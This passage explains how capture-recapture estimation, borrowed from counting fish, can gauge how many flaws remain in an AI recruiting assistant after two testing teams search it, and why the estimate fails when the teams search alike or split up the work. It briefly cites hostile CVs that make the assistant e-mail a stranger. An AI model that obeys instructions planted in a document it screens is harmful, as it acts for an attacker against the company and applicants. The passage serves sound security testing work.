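Even perfect records include only the flaws that someone has found. Testers can estimate how many remain with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With two teams of testers, the flaws that both teams find correspond to the marked fish in the second catch.

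Take an invented example. One team finds 40 flaws in the recruiting assistant and another, working independently, finds 20, with 10 in common. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. If its 40 flaws are half, there are 80 in total:

total ≈ (40 × 20) ÷ 10 = 80

Together the teams found 50 different flaws (40 + 20 − 10), so about 30 of the estimated 80 remain. The estimate is rough because the teams found so few flaws in common. A standard calculation puts the total between about 50, which would mean almost nothing is left, and a little over 100.

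The method assumes that a flaw's chance of being found by one team doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. This assumption fails if both teams look in the same places. If they test only the chat window, and the assistant has another 120 flaws in its database, calendar connection and login page, the estimate would still be 80 when the true total is 200.

It can also fail if both teams search the whole system, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Imagine an assistant with 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average:

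1. Each team finds 18 easy flaws and 8 hard ones, or 26.
2. The teams have about 17 in common, nearly all of them easy.
3. The formula gives (26 × 26) ÷ 17, or about 40 flaws.
4. The teams have found 35 different flaws between them, so the company thinks that about 5 are left. In fact there are 65.

Two teams that use the same scanner or start from the same OWASP list are likely to underestimate the total number of flaws. They overestimate it if they divide up the work. For example, if one team reviews code and the other writes hostile CVs, they may find only one flaw in common, and 40 and 20 findings would then suggest a total of 800 (40 × 20 ÷ 1).

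The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same flaw. If both use a CV to make the assistant e-mail a stranger, but word the CV differently, they could record one flaw or two, and the estimate would depend on their choice. If the company could tell easy flaws from hard ones, estimating the two groups separately would correct the error in the example. But on average the two teams would both find less than one of the same hard flaws, far too few for a reliable estimate of how many are left.
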